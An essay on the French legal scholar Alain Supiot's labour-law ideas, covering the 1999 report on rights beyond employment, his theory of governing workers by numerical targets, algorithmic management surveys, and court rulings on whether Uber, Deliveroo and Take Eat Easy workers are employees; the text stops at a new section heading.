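# Alain Supiot on work, digital platforms and the digital revolution in labour law

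## Supiot and the 1999 report on rights beyond employment

Alain Supiot is a French legal scholar who works on labour law and the theory of law. He was born in Nantes in 1949 and taught at Poitiers and Nantes. From 2012 to 2019 he held a chair on the welfare state and globalisation at the Collège de France, a research institution in Paris. He also sat on the Global Commission on the Future of Work, which the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, set up in the late 2010s. Adrián Goldin, an Argentine labour lawyer, notes in his preface to Supiot's *El trabajo ya no es lo que fue* (2022) that no other professor of labour law was a member. In 2025 Supiot received the Bob Hepple Award for lifetime achievement in labour law, according to the Collège de France's profile *Alain Supiot*. His acceptance speech, given in Bangkok, is listed under 2026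 in the Collège de France's *Alain Supiot publications en ligne* (2026).

Labour lawyers often use "the Supiot report" to mean a study that the European Commission ordered in 1996 from a group of experts chaired by Supiot. The final text, Supiot, Casas, De Munck and colleagues' *Transformation of labour and future of labour law in Europe* (1998), is dated June 1998. It came out as a book in French in 1999 and in English as Supiot and Meadows's *Beyond Employment* (2001). The report's main proposal is that social rights should follow a person through jobs, training, family care and self-employment, instead of starting and stopping with each employment contract.

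### Obedience for security

Labour law in Europe rests on subordination, which is the employer's legal power to give orders, check that the worker carries them out and punish failure. Courts look for this power when they decide whether someone has an employment contract. If they find it, the worker gets the protection of labour law, including limits on hours and rules on dismissal. Otherwise, the worker is normally self-employed and lacks most of that protection.

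Supiot and colleagues described the post-war employment relationship as an exchange in which the employee accepted close discipline in return for a stable full-time job and social insurance that also covered his family. They called this model Fordist, after the large factory with narrow jobs and a hierarchy of managers. Its ideal worker was a man who trained briefly, stayed in one firm or occupation, and retired a few years before he died. Women did the unpaid work at home that made his working hours possible, and entered the labour market on worse terms.

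Supiot later put more stress on what workers had given up. In a 2009 interview with *New Left Review*, he drew on the Italian trade unionist Bruno Trentin, who had argued that unions and left-wing parties let managers organise work for efficiency alone and turned to bargaining over pay and security. On this reading, the exchange was unsatisfactory even while it lasted, which helps to explain why Supiot never simply asked for its return.

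### What the experts found

The group had nine members from eight countries: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. These were eight of the fifteen member states at the time, as Leroux and Goffin point out in *Résumé du "Rapport Supiot"* (2001). The members answered questionnaires on five themes, and Supiot drafted the final text from 45 national reports and seven syntheses. In October 1997 they presented an interim version to unions, employers and officials in Nantes. That discussion led them to add a chapter on women's work.

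Supiot and colleagues found that self-employment's share of total employment was roughly stable across Europe, although they had expected it to grow. In 1994 it stood at 24.1% in Italy, 12.9% in the United Kingdom and 9.3% in Germany. The make-up of self-employment had changed, with fewer farmers and more people in services, especially services to companies. They saw two opposite motives behind this change. Some firms wanted the inventiveness of skilled independent workers, while others wanted to avoid labour law and social contributions, like the French taxi companies that replaced employed drivers with drivers who rented the car and bore the risk of a bad day.

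Some workers were neither clearly employees nor clearly self-employed, because they took few orders but depended on one client for their income. German law already gave some of them rights to time off and collective bargaining if they earned more than half their income from a main client and needed protection much as employees did. The experts wanted a common labour law that covered these workers, with special branches for different degrees of dependence. They also wanted courts to keep looking at how people actually worked, whatever the contract was called.

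Subcontracting raised a different problem. Workers might have a sound employment contract with a supplier, but a large client firm's decisions could determine how many people the supplier employed, how it trained them and how it organised their day. The client firm had no legal tie to these workers, and their representatives could not negotiate with it. The experts found only scattered remedies. For example, Spanish law made client firms guarantee certain debts of their subcontractors, and a 1992 European directive required companies on the same building site to coordinate safety.

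In the Fordist model, working time had limited the employer's hold on the worker's life and measured what the employer had to pay for. Both uses assume a clear line between work and free time. Supiot and colleagues thought this line was blurring, because employees could take training leave within their contracts while paid work encroached on their evenings and weekends. They proposed that law and bargaining should consider all of a worker's time, including family life and unpaid work.

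The European Court of Justice drew part of that line in its SIMAP judgment of October 2000, which Mayer (2002) recounts in a conference paper with the same title as the report. The court held that all on-call time is working time if workers must be present at the workplace, but that only the hours they actually work count if they need only be reachable.

The experts' most important finding for the proposals was that companies asked employees for more skill, initiative and adaptability than before but no longer promised them a future in return. The figures on insecurity varied more between countries than this diagnosis suggests. In Spain, temporary jobs made up 42% of private-sector employment. In the United Kingdom, where the law barely restricted them, they had risen from 5% to only about 7% of all jobs. Insecurity clearly had more than one cause, and the law alone did not predict it.

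### Rights that follow the person

Supiot and colleagues proposed a new status, the *état professionnel des personnes*, or occupational status of persons. It would cover a person from cradle to grave, and a permanent job would be one of several situations inside it. They rejected two other courses open to unions and legislators. One was to defend the permanent job at all costs, and the other was to accept that it was shrinking and give everyone else a minimum. They argued that either would split society into protected employees and the rest.

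To extend rights beyond employment, Supiot and his colleagues needed a legal concept wider than employment but narrower than life in general. They chose work, which they defined by obligation. A walk in the mountains is leisure for a tourist but work for the guide, because the guide has undertaken to do it. The obligation may come from a contract or from the law, and the work may be paid or unpaid. Bringing up children and volunteering under a commitment therefore both count as work. They thought "activity", the term then popular in French debates, was too vague to carry specific rights.

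The 1999 report sorted social rights into four concentric circles. The outermost holds universal rights, which people have whether or not they work. Family benefits were the clearest example, followed by health care. The second holds rights that come from unpaid work, such as pension credits for raising children. The third covers everyone in an occupation, whether or not they are employees, and includes health and safety rules. Only the innermost circle depends on subordination, and its rights increase with the degree of subordination. Equal treatment of women and men applies in all four.

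The experts said they had found these circles in existing law and had examples for each, which gives the scheme some support. But it does not determine which right belongs in which circle. Whether income during illness should be in the first circle or the fourth is a political question with significant financial consequences.

Social drawing rights would let people choose to move between situations. Older social insurance pays when something bad happens, such as an accident or redundancy. A drawing right works more like an account, in which the holder builds up a reserve of time or money and later decides when to use it. The right is "social" because others contribute to the reserve and because the holder may spend it only on purposes that society recognises as useful, such as training or care. Here too the experts pointed to precedents, including training leave, time-savings accounts and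 paid time off for staff representatives.

In a hypothetical case, Anna works as a bookkeeper for ten years, resigns, cares for her father for a year, and then becomes self-employed. In one country all her rights depend on her job, while in another the scheme applies and she has also earned ten days of paid leave for each year as a bookkeeper, 100 in total.

| Anna's right | If it depends on the job | Under the occupational status |
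|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | Ends when she resigns | Continues throughout |
| Pension record after the care year | 10 years | 11 years |
| Safety rules once she is self-employed | Do not apply | Apply |
| Reserve of paid leave | Lost | 100 days |
| Protection against dismissal | Ends when she resigns | Ends when she resigns |

If a day of leave pays €80, her reserve of 100 days is worth €8,000. A year has about 250 working days, so the reserve covers 40% of the year she spends with her father. The other 150 days are unpaid unless the state or an insurance fund adds to the account. The scheme also does not make Anna an employee of her clients, and she loses the rights that exist only because an employer has power over her.

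### Computers in the report

Supiot and colleagues mentioned information technology as one of the forces breaking up the Fordist firm, but none of the seven chapters is about it. It raised the skill that many tasks required, made outsourcing easier, and had produced a new kind of home worker linked to the workplace by computer. They also saw new technology as one cause of greater independence at work.

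The experts did notice that managers who gave workers this independence began to judge results instead of specifying each task. They wrote that "constraint does not disappear"; workers internalise it. That remark comes close to what Supiot would later call the programming of workers, but in 1998 he and his colleagues tied it to management methods and pay by results. Ride and delivery apps did not yet exist, and the chapter on employers' power does not discuss software that itself assigns or rates work.

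### Money, enforcement and the employment contract

On 8 July 2000 Supiot discussed the report at the London School of Economics with eleven others, including the labour economist Richard Freeman and the labour lawyer Simon Deakin. The transcript appeared as Marsden and Stephenson's *Labour law and social insurance in the new economy* (2001). The hard parts of any such scheme are paying for the new rights, enforcing them and keeping the employment contract strong.

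The report is least detailed on funding. Supiot and colleagues named the state, social security, mutual funds, employers and workers as possible payers, but conceded that no general framework connected the existing arrangements. They gave no contribution rate for a general system of drawing rights. They knew the revenue was fragile. Two German states had estimated that false self-employment cost 10 billion marks a year in lost social contributions.

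The best economic reply came later, in Deakin's *The 'Capability' Concept and the Evolution of European Social Policy* (2005). Deakin adopted the report's use of "capability", the economist Amartya Sen's term for what a person is really able to do or be. He argued, against free-market critics who hold that social rights disturb the market, that many people cannot take part in a market at all without housing, training and some security against risk. These rights may therefore bring more people into work and raise production. This is a good argument for some spending, but it does not establish how much, or whether Anna's 100 days would pay for themselves.

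The experts themselves recognised that enforcement was difficult. Labour law was weakest in small firms, where many of its rules did not apply and others had little effect, and these firms provided most jobs in most member states. To address this, the experts proposed putting the new status into law, and they criticised an earlier French proposal, the "activity contract", for being experimental and voluntary. A reserve held outside the firm would also survive the firm's bankruptcy, unlike an employer's promise. But someone would still have to make small employers, and clients who denied being employers, pay into it.

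The danger to the employment contract is harder to dismiss. If people carry their security with them, a government can argue that it no longer matters how easily they lose a job. Deakin, who was sympathetic, expected that many features of existing labour law "would not survive unscathed" in the move from passive protection to what the report called active security. Supiot answered in *New Left Review* that thinking about labour beyond employment no more abolishes employment than thinking beyond France abolishes France. The report's innermost circle supports him, since it keeps the rights that come with subordination. His reading of the text seems right, but the worry was more plausible as a forecast of what politicians would take from it.

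### What became of the proposal

By 2002 Mayer was already explaining the report's "active security" as "flexicurity", the European Commission's later term for combining easier hiring and firing with support between jobs. Supiot rejected flexicurity. In 2009 he told *New Left Review* that the report had helped to loosen a rigid debate but that European institutions had not taken up its basic idea, "that there is no wealth other than human beings". He said the Commission was adapting people to markets when it should have done the reverse, citing its 2007 paper on flexicurity as an example.

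His verdict is right about the report's central proposal, since the Union never created an occupational status or a general system of drawing rights, but it is a little harsh on the rest. Mayer lists European rules on family leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts, and two directives against discrimination adopted in 2000. Deakin saw the capability idea beginning to appear in the Court's decisions on free movement, though much less in employment policy. French unions also drew on the report. By Supiot's own account, the CGT began to speak of "professional social security" and the CFDT of securing people's career paths.

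Flammarion reissued the French book in March 2016, according to the Collège de France's notice *Beyond employment*. France was then debating a reform of its labour code. In the new foreword, later translated as *Para além do emprego*, Supiot explained that the text was unchanged because it had, unfortunately, lost none of its relevance. He blamed the collapse of "social Europe" on how the European Union had admitted the former communist countries, on the euro and on the financial crisis.

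Supiot could best claim foresight about the euro. The experts had warned in 1998 that states without a currency to devalue might have only wages left to adjust. Supiot pointed to Greece, where cuts under the rescue programme left hospital staff working between 60 and 93 hours a week. He also attacked the Court's decisions of 2007 and 2008 that limited strikes against relocation and let companies pay posted workers less than local collective agreements required. These examples support his account of why the political climate turned, but they offer little evidence on whether drawing rights would have worked, because nobody had tried them on that scale.

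France did try something smaller, the personal activity account (*compte personnel d'activité*), created by a law of 17 August 2015. In his preface to Supiot's book, Goldin treats it as a direct result of Supiot's thinking. The account carries credits from one job to the next. It covers training and the prevention of occupational risks, and it recognises some volunteering and unpaid care. The training account is the main part still in use, and France has counted its credits in euros instead of hours since 2019. Anna could use it to pay for a course before opening her business, but it would give her no income for the year with her father.

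## How computers changed the control of workers

In 1998 Supiot and his fellow experts treated computers as one of several forces changing the firm. Supiot later made computers central to his account, arguing that they had given managers a new model of what a worker is, and that the same model now shapes how people run companies and governments.

### From orders to targets

Taylorism takes its name from Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who broke factory jobs into small movements around 1900 and prescribed how workers should perform each one. Engineers did the thinking, and the worker was supposed to act like a machine, doing only what its operator made it do.

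Supiot (2022) argues in *État social et mondialisation*, the summary of his last lecture course at the Collège de France, that the computer changed this model. Managers now expect a worker to act like a device that receives a target, reads incoming signals and corrects its own course until it reaches the target. He calls this the programming of workers and contrasts it with subordination to orders.

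A hospital might set each ward a target of five days for the average patient stay. Software recalculates the average every night and shows it to the head of the ward in green or red. She decides which patients could leave sooner, without being ordered to send any particular one home, and sees the next morning whether the figure has moved. A Taylorist manager would have given her a procedure to follow, whereas here she must work out for herself how to meet the target.

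Supiot sees this as circular, because engineers modelled computers on their idea of human intelligence, and managers then applied that model to their employees.

Supiot developed the idea over many years. His own bibliography, *Publications* (2026), includes a 1983 article on factory farming and labour law. Companies in that field had tightly controlled nominally independent farmers since the 1960s. In "Les nouveaux visages de la subordination" (2000), "the new faces of subordination", he kept the old word for the employer's power but described employees who were gaining autonomy while the self-employed were losing some of theirs. He included technology alongside work and law in the title of "Travail, droit et technique" (2002). A 2010 interview was headlined "People are not programmable computers". He set out the full theory in his lectures of 2012 to 2014 and the book that followed, *La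 Gouvernance par les nombres* (2015), published in English as *Governance by Numbers* in 2017.

"Bipedal computers" was the title of Supiot's May 2024 interview with the Belgian newspaper *L'Écho*. He used the phrase again in his June 2025 award speech, published as *Labour law and debt of life* (2026), where he said that Taylorism had treated workers "like decerebrate cogs", meaning parts without a brain. "Bipedal computers" instead describes workers whose brains the employer wants to use.

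### Managers, firms and states

Supiot thinks programming people through targets reaches much further than Taylor's methods, which covered manual and clerical workers, because targets can apply to anyone whose results can be counted. Executives have to deliver value to shareholders, and self-employed people can be just as exposed, such as the drivers whom ride apps steer through customer ratings. He connects this with the "nudges" recommended by the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who want to arrange people's choices so that they tend towards the desired option without being ordered to. Governments steer by economic growth, employment and purchasing power, and no longer ask what the work is for.

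Supiot uses the term "governance by numbers" for this way of steering people, firms and states by measured targets instead of by laws that set limits. A driver under a speed limit may go wherever she likes as long as she stays below it, while a driver with a target of 20 deliveries an hour has to direct every decision on the road toward that fixed result.

In *Escaping Labor Law's Matrix* (2019), a long review of the English edition, Alan Bogg, a labour lawyer at the University of Bristol, retraces the history behind governance by numbers. In Supiot's account, Soviet planners already ruled by numbers, but they imposed the plan through legal commands, so he calls this "government" by numbers. Free-market thinkers contributed the belief that individuals who pursue their own interests will adjust to one another without commands. Governance by numbers combines the two, leaving people formally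 free while targets shape how they use that freedom.

Law, too, can become a number in a calculation. Supiot's example is the French reform under President Macron that made judges follow a fixed scale when they compensate unfair dismissal. An employer can now calculate in advance what breaking the law will cost. If an unfair dismissal would save a company €30,000 and the scale caps compensation at €20,000, the company gains at least €10,000.

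Where common rules weaken, Supiot expects people and companies to seek protection through what he calls ties of allegiance. Each person or company serves someone stronger and relies on the loyalty of someone weaker, as a supplier serves a large client and relies on its own subcontractors. In an earlier course summary, Supiot wrote that such ties were spreading while public and private power mixed.

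Bogg admires the book but finds Supiot "too categorical" on the withering of the state and the dethronement of law. Governments in Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom were reasserting state power, often through harsh legislation. Courts were still protecting workers. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck down fees that had priced many people out of employment tribunals, and an Ontario appeal court refused to enforce a clause requiring a worker's dispute with Uber to be arbitrated in the Netherlands.

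These are good counter-examples, and extending the model to states raises another difficulty. A government that misses its growth target can change the target or argue that growth matters less than health, but the head of the ward can do neither. The theory is most convincing where someone sets a target for someone else and can punish failure.

### The denial of thought and the denial of reality

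In his introduction to *Le travail au XXIe siècle*, a book for the ILO's centenary, Supiot (2019) distinguishes two ways work becomes inhuman, which he calls the denial of thought and the denial of reality.

The denial of thought means organising people's work as if they were animals or machines, with no chance for them to reflect on its meaning and content or to say what they think of it. It predates the factory, and in early seventeenth-century France it was already the condition of the "gens de bras", day labourers who had only their arms to hire out. The jurist Charles Loyseau ranked them at the very bottom of the common people, below anyone with a trade.

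Supiot considers the denial of reality typical of modern times. This denial cuts work off from the physical or social world it is supposed to act on. People work to meet a figure and lose touch with what it was meant to measure.

Both could occur on the same hospital ward. The nurse faces the denial of thought when she works through a timed list of tasks on a handheld device, with nowhere to record that a patient is frightened or that the order of the tasks makes no sense. The head of the ward can decide how to run it, but she has to bring down the average length of stay. Suppose she has ten patients who each need six days of care, 60 days in all, and she sends four of them home two days early. Two of the four fall ill again and return for three days each, which the software counts as new stays. The ward has now given 58 days of care, only two fewer than planned, but they are spread over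 12 stays, so the average falls from 6 days to 4.8 and the figure on her screen turns green.

The example also shows why giving staff more autonomy does not necessarily solve the problem. The head of the ward already has plenty of autonomy, but she has no say in the target and no way to report that it no longer measures what matters. Supiot links the denial of reality to a rise in fraud and shoddy work, which is plausible because both can improve the figure.

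### New power or better instruments?

Supiot argues that this control is more than Taylorism with faster measurement, because it works from the inside. Taylor also set quotas and timed workers, and managers could punish anyone who fell behind, but his workers followed a rule that came from outside. The programmed worker, in a sentence that Bogg quotes from the book, "reacts to the information reaching him from his environment".

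Bogg accepts this distinction and shows that it could matter in court. In 2017 the Taylor Review, an inquiry for the British government led by the policy adviser Matthew Taylor, proposed an intermediate employment status defined by "control". Bogg objected that judges would look for outward signs of control, such as instructions and supervision, and could miss workers who are controlled through targets. In the ward example, a judge would find no orders to discharge patients.

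Bogg also uses Supiot to question rules that labour lawyers tend to welcome. In 2019, in a case that a Spanish union brought against Deutsche Bank, the European Court of Justice held that employers must have a system for recording daily working time. Without records, limits on hours are hard to enforce. But Bogg asks how far the measuring would go, and mentions a wristband that Amazon had patented to track the movements of warehouse workers. A law against excessive hours could give employers a reason to collect more data.

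Two large surveys give some idea of how common such tools have become. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu for the OECD, analyses a survey of managers in more than 6,000 firms. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed about 70,000 workers in all 27 member states for *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2025), and 37% reported digital monitoring of their working hours.

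These surveys show that algorithmic management is common and extends far beyond ride and delivery apps, but not that most of it is programming in Supiot's sense. The OECD figures count a firm as a user if it has even one tool, and software that records hours does the same job as the punch clocks of Taylor's time. To test Supiot's claim, a survey would need questions on whether workers receive targets, how often they get feedback, and whether they choose their own methods.

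Evidence also suggests that employers used autonomy to control workers before the current software existed. *From Workers' Subordination to Domination*, a French labour-law article, starts from sociological studies of Toyotism, the Japanese production system that gives teams more responsibility. It traces how employers gained power over employees' time under the cover of autonomy, through legal techniques that require no algorithm, such as annualised hours and contracts that count days worked instead of hours. The article proposes adding "domination" to subordination as a test of the employment contract.

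Supiot uses an example from farming to show that the legal problem of platform work is far from new. From the 1960s, French food companies supplied farmers with raw materials, bought the finished product and dictated how to produce it, while the farmers remained legally independent.

The most defensible conclusion is that programming workers differs in kind from giving them orders, but that it is older than the computer and has not replaced Taylorism. Many workplaces use both. A warehouse can tell a picker which shelf to visit next and also show him his hourly picking rate, so that he follows orders, as under Taylorism, and corrects his own performance, as under programming. Software made this combination cheap enough for employers to apply to almost everyone, all day. That is a large change, but a less clear-cut one than in Supiot's formula, where programming succeeds subordination. Bogg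 took a similar view of the book as a whole, calling it the beginning of a research project whose claims people now needed to examine "in the real world of work".

### Mental health and the design of software

Supiot's most practical proposal draws on health and safety law. French employers have a duty to prevent occupational risks. They can often meet this duty for physical risks by changing an object, such as by putting a guard on a saw. Supiot argues that this approach fails for mental health, because the danger often lies in how the employer organises the work. Preventing burnout requires examining targets, workloads and managers' behaviour.

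France's highest court for private disputes, the Cour de cassation, has already condemned "management by fear" as a breach of the employer's duty of prevention. Supiot argues that if a way of managing people can breach this safety duty, the duty should also cover the design of algorithms that direct, monitor or punish employees.

The inference seems sound, because it would be odd if an employer were liable for a manager who humiliates staff every morning, but not for software that does the same by publishing a ranking of the slowest five. In practice, the duty would require the employer to check, before switching the software on, how often it sends warnings, who can see a person's score, and whether the target rises each time the team meets it. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work already requires platforms to assess psychosocial risks from their automated systems.

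Harm caused by software is harder to prove than harm caused by a manager who shouts, because colleagues can testify to the shouting. With software, a worker has to show that a particular setting caused the harm, often without access to the settings, which an outside supplier may keep secret. Supiot also writes of a "spectacular" rise in mental illness at work, but his summary gives no figures and does not separate the effect of software from that of job insecurity or understaffing. The OECD survey offers a little support, since just over a quarter of the managers worried that such tools did not adequately protect workers' health.

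Supiot does not think the technology makes any of this inevitable. The employer chose the five-day target for the ward and can choose another. He thinks computers can spread initiative through a firm by letting people at every level work together directly. Bogg notes that Supiot treats French health and safety cases as a way for workers to resist management by objectives.

### What machines can make and what work does for people

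In the 2019 course, Supiot also said he hoped computers would take over everything calculable, so that people could concentrate on the part of work that requires freedom, creativity or attention to others. He said no machine is capable of these. He calls this part of work "poietic", from the Greek word for making.

This has held up poorly as a claim about what machines can produce. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. People chose the problem and wrote the test, but the system found a new method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method needs 48 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, while the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49.

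Finding a new way to calculate is a different task from applying a known one, and people usually call it creative. Supiot could be defended on the grounds that mathematics was always calculable, so the machine took only work he had already assigned to it. But if "calculable" covers whatever a machine turns out to be able to do, the claim can never be wrong and no longer helps predict which jobs will remain.

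Freedom and attention to others are harder to test. A program can write a message that comforts a patient, but the message alone cannot establish whether anyone is there to attend to her in Supiot's sense. A hospital may still consider only the message when it sets its budget.

In his introduction to the centenary book, Supiot also says that, whatever machines can produce, human work differs from theirs because it always acts on the worker as well as on the world. To carve the *Pietà*, Michelangelo needed both an image of it in his mind and hands trained by years of work in marble. People learn what they can and cannot do by meeting resistance from real things. Supiot quotes the philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote that reason grasps the world through work and masters the "mad imagination". He therefore calls work a school of reason, and he thinks a universal basic income could not make up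 for shutting young people out of it.

A machine that carves a better statue doesn't train anyone's hands, and mathematicians learn nothing from a new way of multiplying matrices until they work through it themselves. So this claim holds, but it proves less about jobs than Supiot may want, because people also learn from reality by raising children, building a boat or studying mathematics for pleasure. By the 1999 report's definition, some of these are work but not employment, and others aren't work at all.

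His later statements fit this claim about the worker better than the claim about machines. In the 2025 speech, Supiot warned that machines now have a hold on people's minds as well as their bodies, from childhood on, and said policy should make digital machines serve humans. In March 2026 he opened a festival on the meaning of work, Campus Condorcet's *Printemps des Humanités* (2026), with the lecture "Pourquoi travailler… et comment ?" ("Why work… and how?").

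Supiot's programme loses support without his 2019 claim that machines could never be creative. If that claim were true, employers would have to keep paying people for creative work, and technology would push jobs in the direction he wants. But if a firm can buy an idea more cheaply from a machine, it has no commercial reason to pay for what a person would have learned by finding it.

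## Are platform workers employees?

Supiot finds the programming of workers, meaning control by targets and feedback, in its purest form on ride and delivery apps. The app companies say that drivers and riders run their own businesses. Whether these workers are entitled to minimum wages, paid leave, sick pay and protection against dismissal depends on whether they are employees, and courts have disagreed on this.

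### What drivers and riders are free to do

The platforms' best argument is that workers can choose whether to work. In April 2017 the Paris court of appeal accepted it in a case against Take Eat Easy, a food delivery company. According to the Cour de cassation (2018), the appeal judges reasoned that the courier picked his time slots each week, could pick none, and never had to justify a holiday. His contract let him deliver for competitors, and he also had a salaried job at a theatre company. The judges concluded that someone with this much freedom over whether to work could not be an employee. The Cour de cassation's *Rapport du Conseiller* (2020) describes a similar argument by Uber in its own French case, that its contract with a driver was for the supply of an app that linked him to potential customers.

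Many drivers say they want this freedom. Jonathan Hall, an economist at Uber, and Alan Krueger of Princeton published a survey of about 600 American drivers, carried out for Uber in late 2014. In it, 73% said they would rather have a job where they set their own schedule and were their own boss than a steady nine-to-five job with some benefits. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Keith Chen and colleagues estimated from the hours Uber drivers chose and what they earned that drivers gained more than twice as much from the arrangement as they would from a less flexible one.

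The survey question implies, however, that benefits come only with fixed hours. Labour law contains no such rule, and an employer may let staff choose their shifts. Dockes (2019), in *Le salariat des plateformes*, sees platform work as a chance to show that labour law can limit employers' power without reducing workers' freedom, but concedes that this has not yet been shown.

Part of the difficulty is cost. Suppose 100 drivers are logged on and there are rides for only 60. If the company owes everyone a minimum wage of €12 an hour, it pays €480 an hour to the 40 who are waiting, and it will soon limit who may log on. Drivers have some of the freedom they value because they bear the cost of waiting themselves.

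*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

### Ratings, nudges and deactivation

Supiot finds five features in most "uberised" services. The company owns the information system. The customer and worker deal directly with each other, but the payment passes through the company. The customer and worker also rate each other, and software automatically penalises workers who fall short and customers who behave badly.

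These features alone don't make anyone an employee. They describe a holiday-rental site almost as well, and few people would call someone who lets her flat through such a site its employee. It matters more who sets the price and what happens to someone who turns down a job.

Supiot cites a study of Uber by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), as evidence of control. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, they analysed posts on drivers' online forums and interviewed seven drivers. Drivers had to accept a trip before they knew the destination. They crossed town to reach high-price areas shown on a map, though the price could fall before they arrived. The app also sent messages encouraging them to stay on the road. Passengers did much of a supervisor's job through their ratings, because a driver whose average fell below roughly 4.6 out of 5 risked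 deactivation, the platforms' term for closing a worker's account. A driver who received five stars from 90 passengers and one star from ten would average 4.6.

Supiot writes that such studies remind him more of Pavlov's dogs than of a liberated worker. The comparison is unfair to the drivers, who used the forums to warn each other against chasing high prices. The study's seven interviews cannot show how common an experience is, drivers who post on forums may be unhappier than those who don't, and Uber has since changed its app. But the study describes a way to direct people without giving them orders.

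Later evidence supports the point about punishment. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for the organisation, also describe a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike.

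### The farm contracts of 1964

Supiot finds a precedent for platform work in the 1960s, when food companies directed legally independent farmers through what French law calls integration contracts. In 1964, he says, the legislature excluded these contracts from labour law and gave farmers some "minimum guarantees" in return. According to Supiot, the guarantees did not prevent poverty or growing distress on farms, most visible in the high suicide rate.

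The precedent of integration contracts in farming is good evidence of what legislators may do when an industry wants to direct workers without having to employ them. It is weaker evidence that the contracts harmed farmers, because Supiot does not compare farmers who had them with other farmers, who also faced debt and falling prices.

This history explains why Supiot places platform work a step below employment, *en deçà de l'emploi*, deliberately reversing the 1999 report's title. In his view, platform workers have to accept an employer's discipline but get none of the security that Fordist employees received in exchange.

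### Take Eat Easy and Uber

On 28 November 2018 the Cour de cassation ruled for the first time on a courier's contract with a platform, Take Eat Easy. The courier had registered as self-employed, so French law presumed that he was not an employee, and he had to prove subordination.

The company paid him €7.50 per delivery and tracked his location by satellite. It also ran a system of "strikes", which appeared in its guide for couriers but not in the general terms of the contract. A courier got one strike for refusing a delivery or cancelling a shift less than 48 hours ahead, and two for booking a shift and not logging on. With two strikes in a month, a courier lost his bonus. Three led to a talk about his motivation, and after four the company closed his account.

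The appeal judges saw that this looked like an employer's power to punish, but thought the courier's free choice of hours outweighed it. The Cour de cassation quashed their decision, holding that they should have found subordination because the company could check the courier's work through tracking and punish through penalty strikes. The court's *Note explicative relative à l’arrêt n°1737 du 28 novembre 2018* (2018) adds that real-time tracking took the company's role beyond putting restaurants, customers and couriers in touch. By the time of the ruling, Take Eat Easy had been bankrupt for two years, and the liquidator had refused to recognise the courier's claim for unpaid deliveries.

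The Cour de cassation went further in the Uber case, because this time it upheld a finding of employment and called the driver's self-employed status fictitious. Its *Arrêt n°374 du 4 mars 2020 (19-13.316)* (2020) treats work within an organised service as a sign of subordination when the employer alone decides how the work is done. The driver could not set his fares or choose his route, and Uber could disconnect him. The judges answered the argument about free hours by saying that a driver may choose when to log on, but once he does, he joins a service that Uber organises.

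### The charters

French legislators had meanwhile tried to give platforms more certainty. A mobility law of December 2019 allowed platforms to adopt a charter of social responsibility covering matters such as decent pay, training and safety. Parliament wanted to stop judges from treating an officially approved charter, or the commitments in it, as a sign of subordination. Supiot had criticised the bill in his 2019 course as an attempt to break the case law, and compared it with 1964.

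The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, largely agreed with that objection. In its decision of 20 December 2019, cited in the Cour de cassation's (2020) note on the Uber case, it struck down the part of the law that limited judges' power to reclassify a contract. Judges could therefore treat a charter's contents, though not its mere existence, as evidence of employment. Otherwise a company could have used its charter to exempt itself from labour law, when only Parliament may decide whom that law covers.

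### Rulings the other way

In the same course Supiot claimed that courts "in all the countries concerned" agreed that platform work had every feature of subordination. This was too strong even then. In November 2017 the British body that decides on union recognition had rejected a claim by Deliveroo riders in north London, because they could send someone else to make a delivery.

The UK Supreme Court confirmed that outcome in November 2023. It held that Deliveroo's riders had no employment relationship of the kind that brings a right to collective bargaining under the European Convention on Human Rights, because they could pass a job to a substitute without asking Deliveroo, ignore offers and work for its competitors. In 2021 the same court had decided that Uber's drivers were "workers", a British category between employee and self-employed, partly because Uber set the fares and penalised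 drivers for refusing trips. The two rulings are compatible because the facts differed, but they do not support a general claim about platform work.

Spain fits Supiot's claim better. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a rider for the delivery app Glovo was an employee. French case law was already mixed. In a case before the Cour de cassation (2022), a ride company argued that fixing the type of car and the price does not amount to subordination. The court quashed a finding of employment because the appeal judges had not shown that the company gave orders, checked the work and punished failures.

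Then, on 9 July 2025, the court accepted for the first time that Uber drivers were self-employed. It had ruled against Uber as recently as March. In *Uber (enfin) sous le seuil de la subordination*, Ranc (2025) lists what had changed. Drivers could now choose their route, and Uber no longer checked it. They saw the minimum price, time and distance before accepting a trip. Three refusals still disconnected them, but they could log back on almost at once. They could also work for other apps and build up their own customers. The judges did not regard Uber's cap on fares as a sign of subordination.

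Uber had made several of these changes to comply with the mobility law of 2019, which forbids platforms from ending a contract because a worker refuses trips and requires them to display the price in advance. Ranc says the platforms had weakened the rules through heavy lobbying. Although Parliament could not stop judges from examining how people actually worked, its law helped change the working conditions they would examine.

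The 2025 rulings also expose a weakness in using subordination to detect programming. Uber gave up control that a judge could easily see, such as the prescribed route, and kept its power over prices. Bogg had warned that judges might miss the kind of control Uber kept. On a more favourable reading, the law worked and drivers now have more real freedom. To decide between the two readings, one would need to know whether drivers who often refuse trips then receive fewer or worse offers. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted unsafe rides for fear of lowering their ratings.

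The 2025 judgments were unpublished, which in French practice means the court did not present them as a new principle. Two weeks earlier, its commercial chamber had found another ride platform liable for unfair competition because it had ignored labour law. Ranc nevertheless expects other platforms to copy Uber.

### Dependence, a middle status or a presumption

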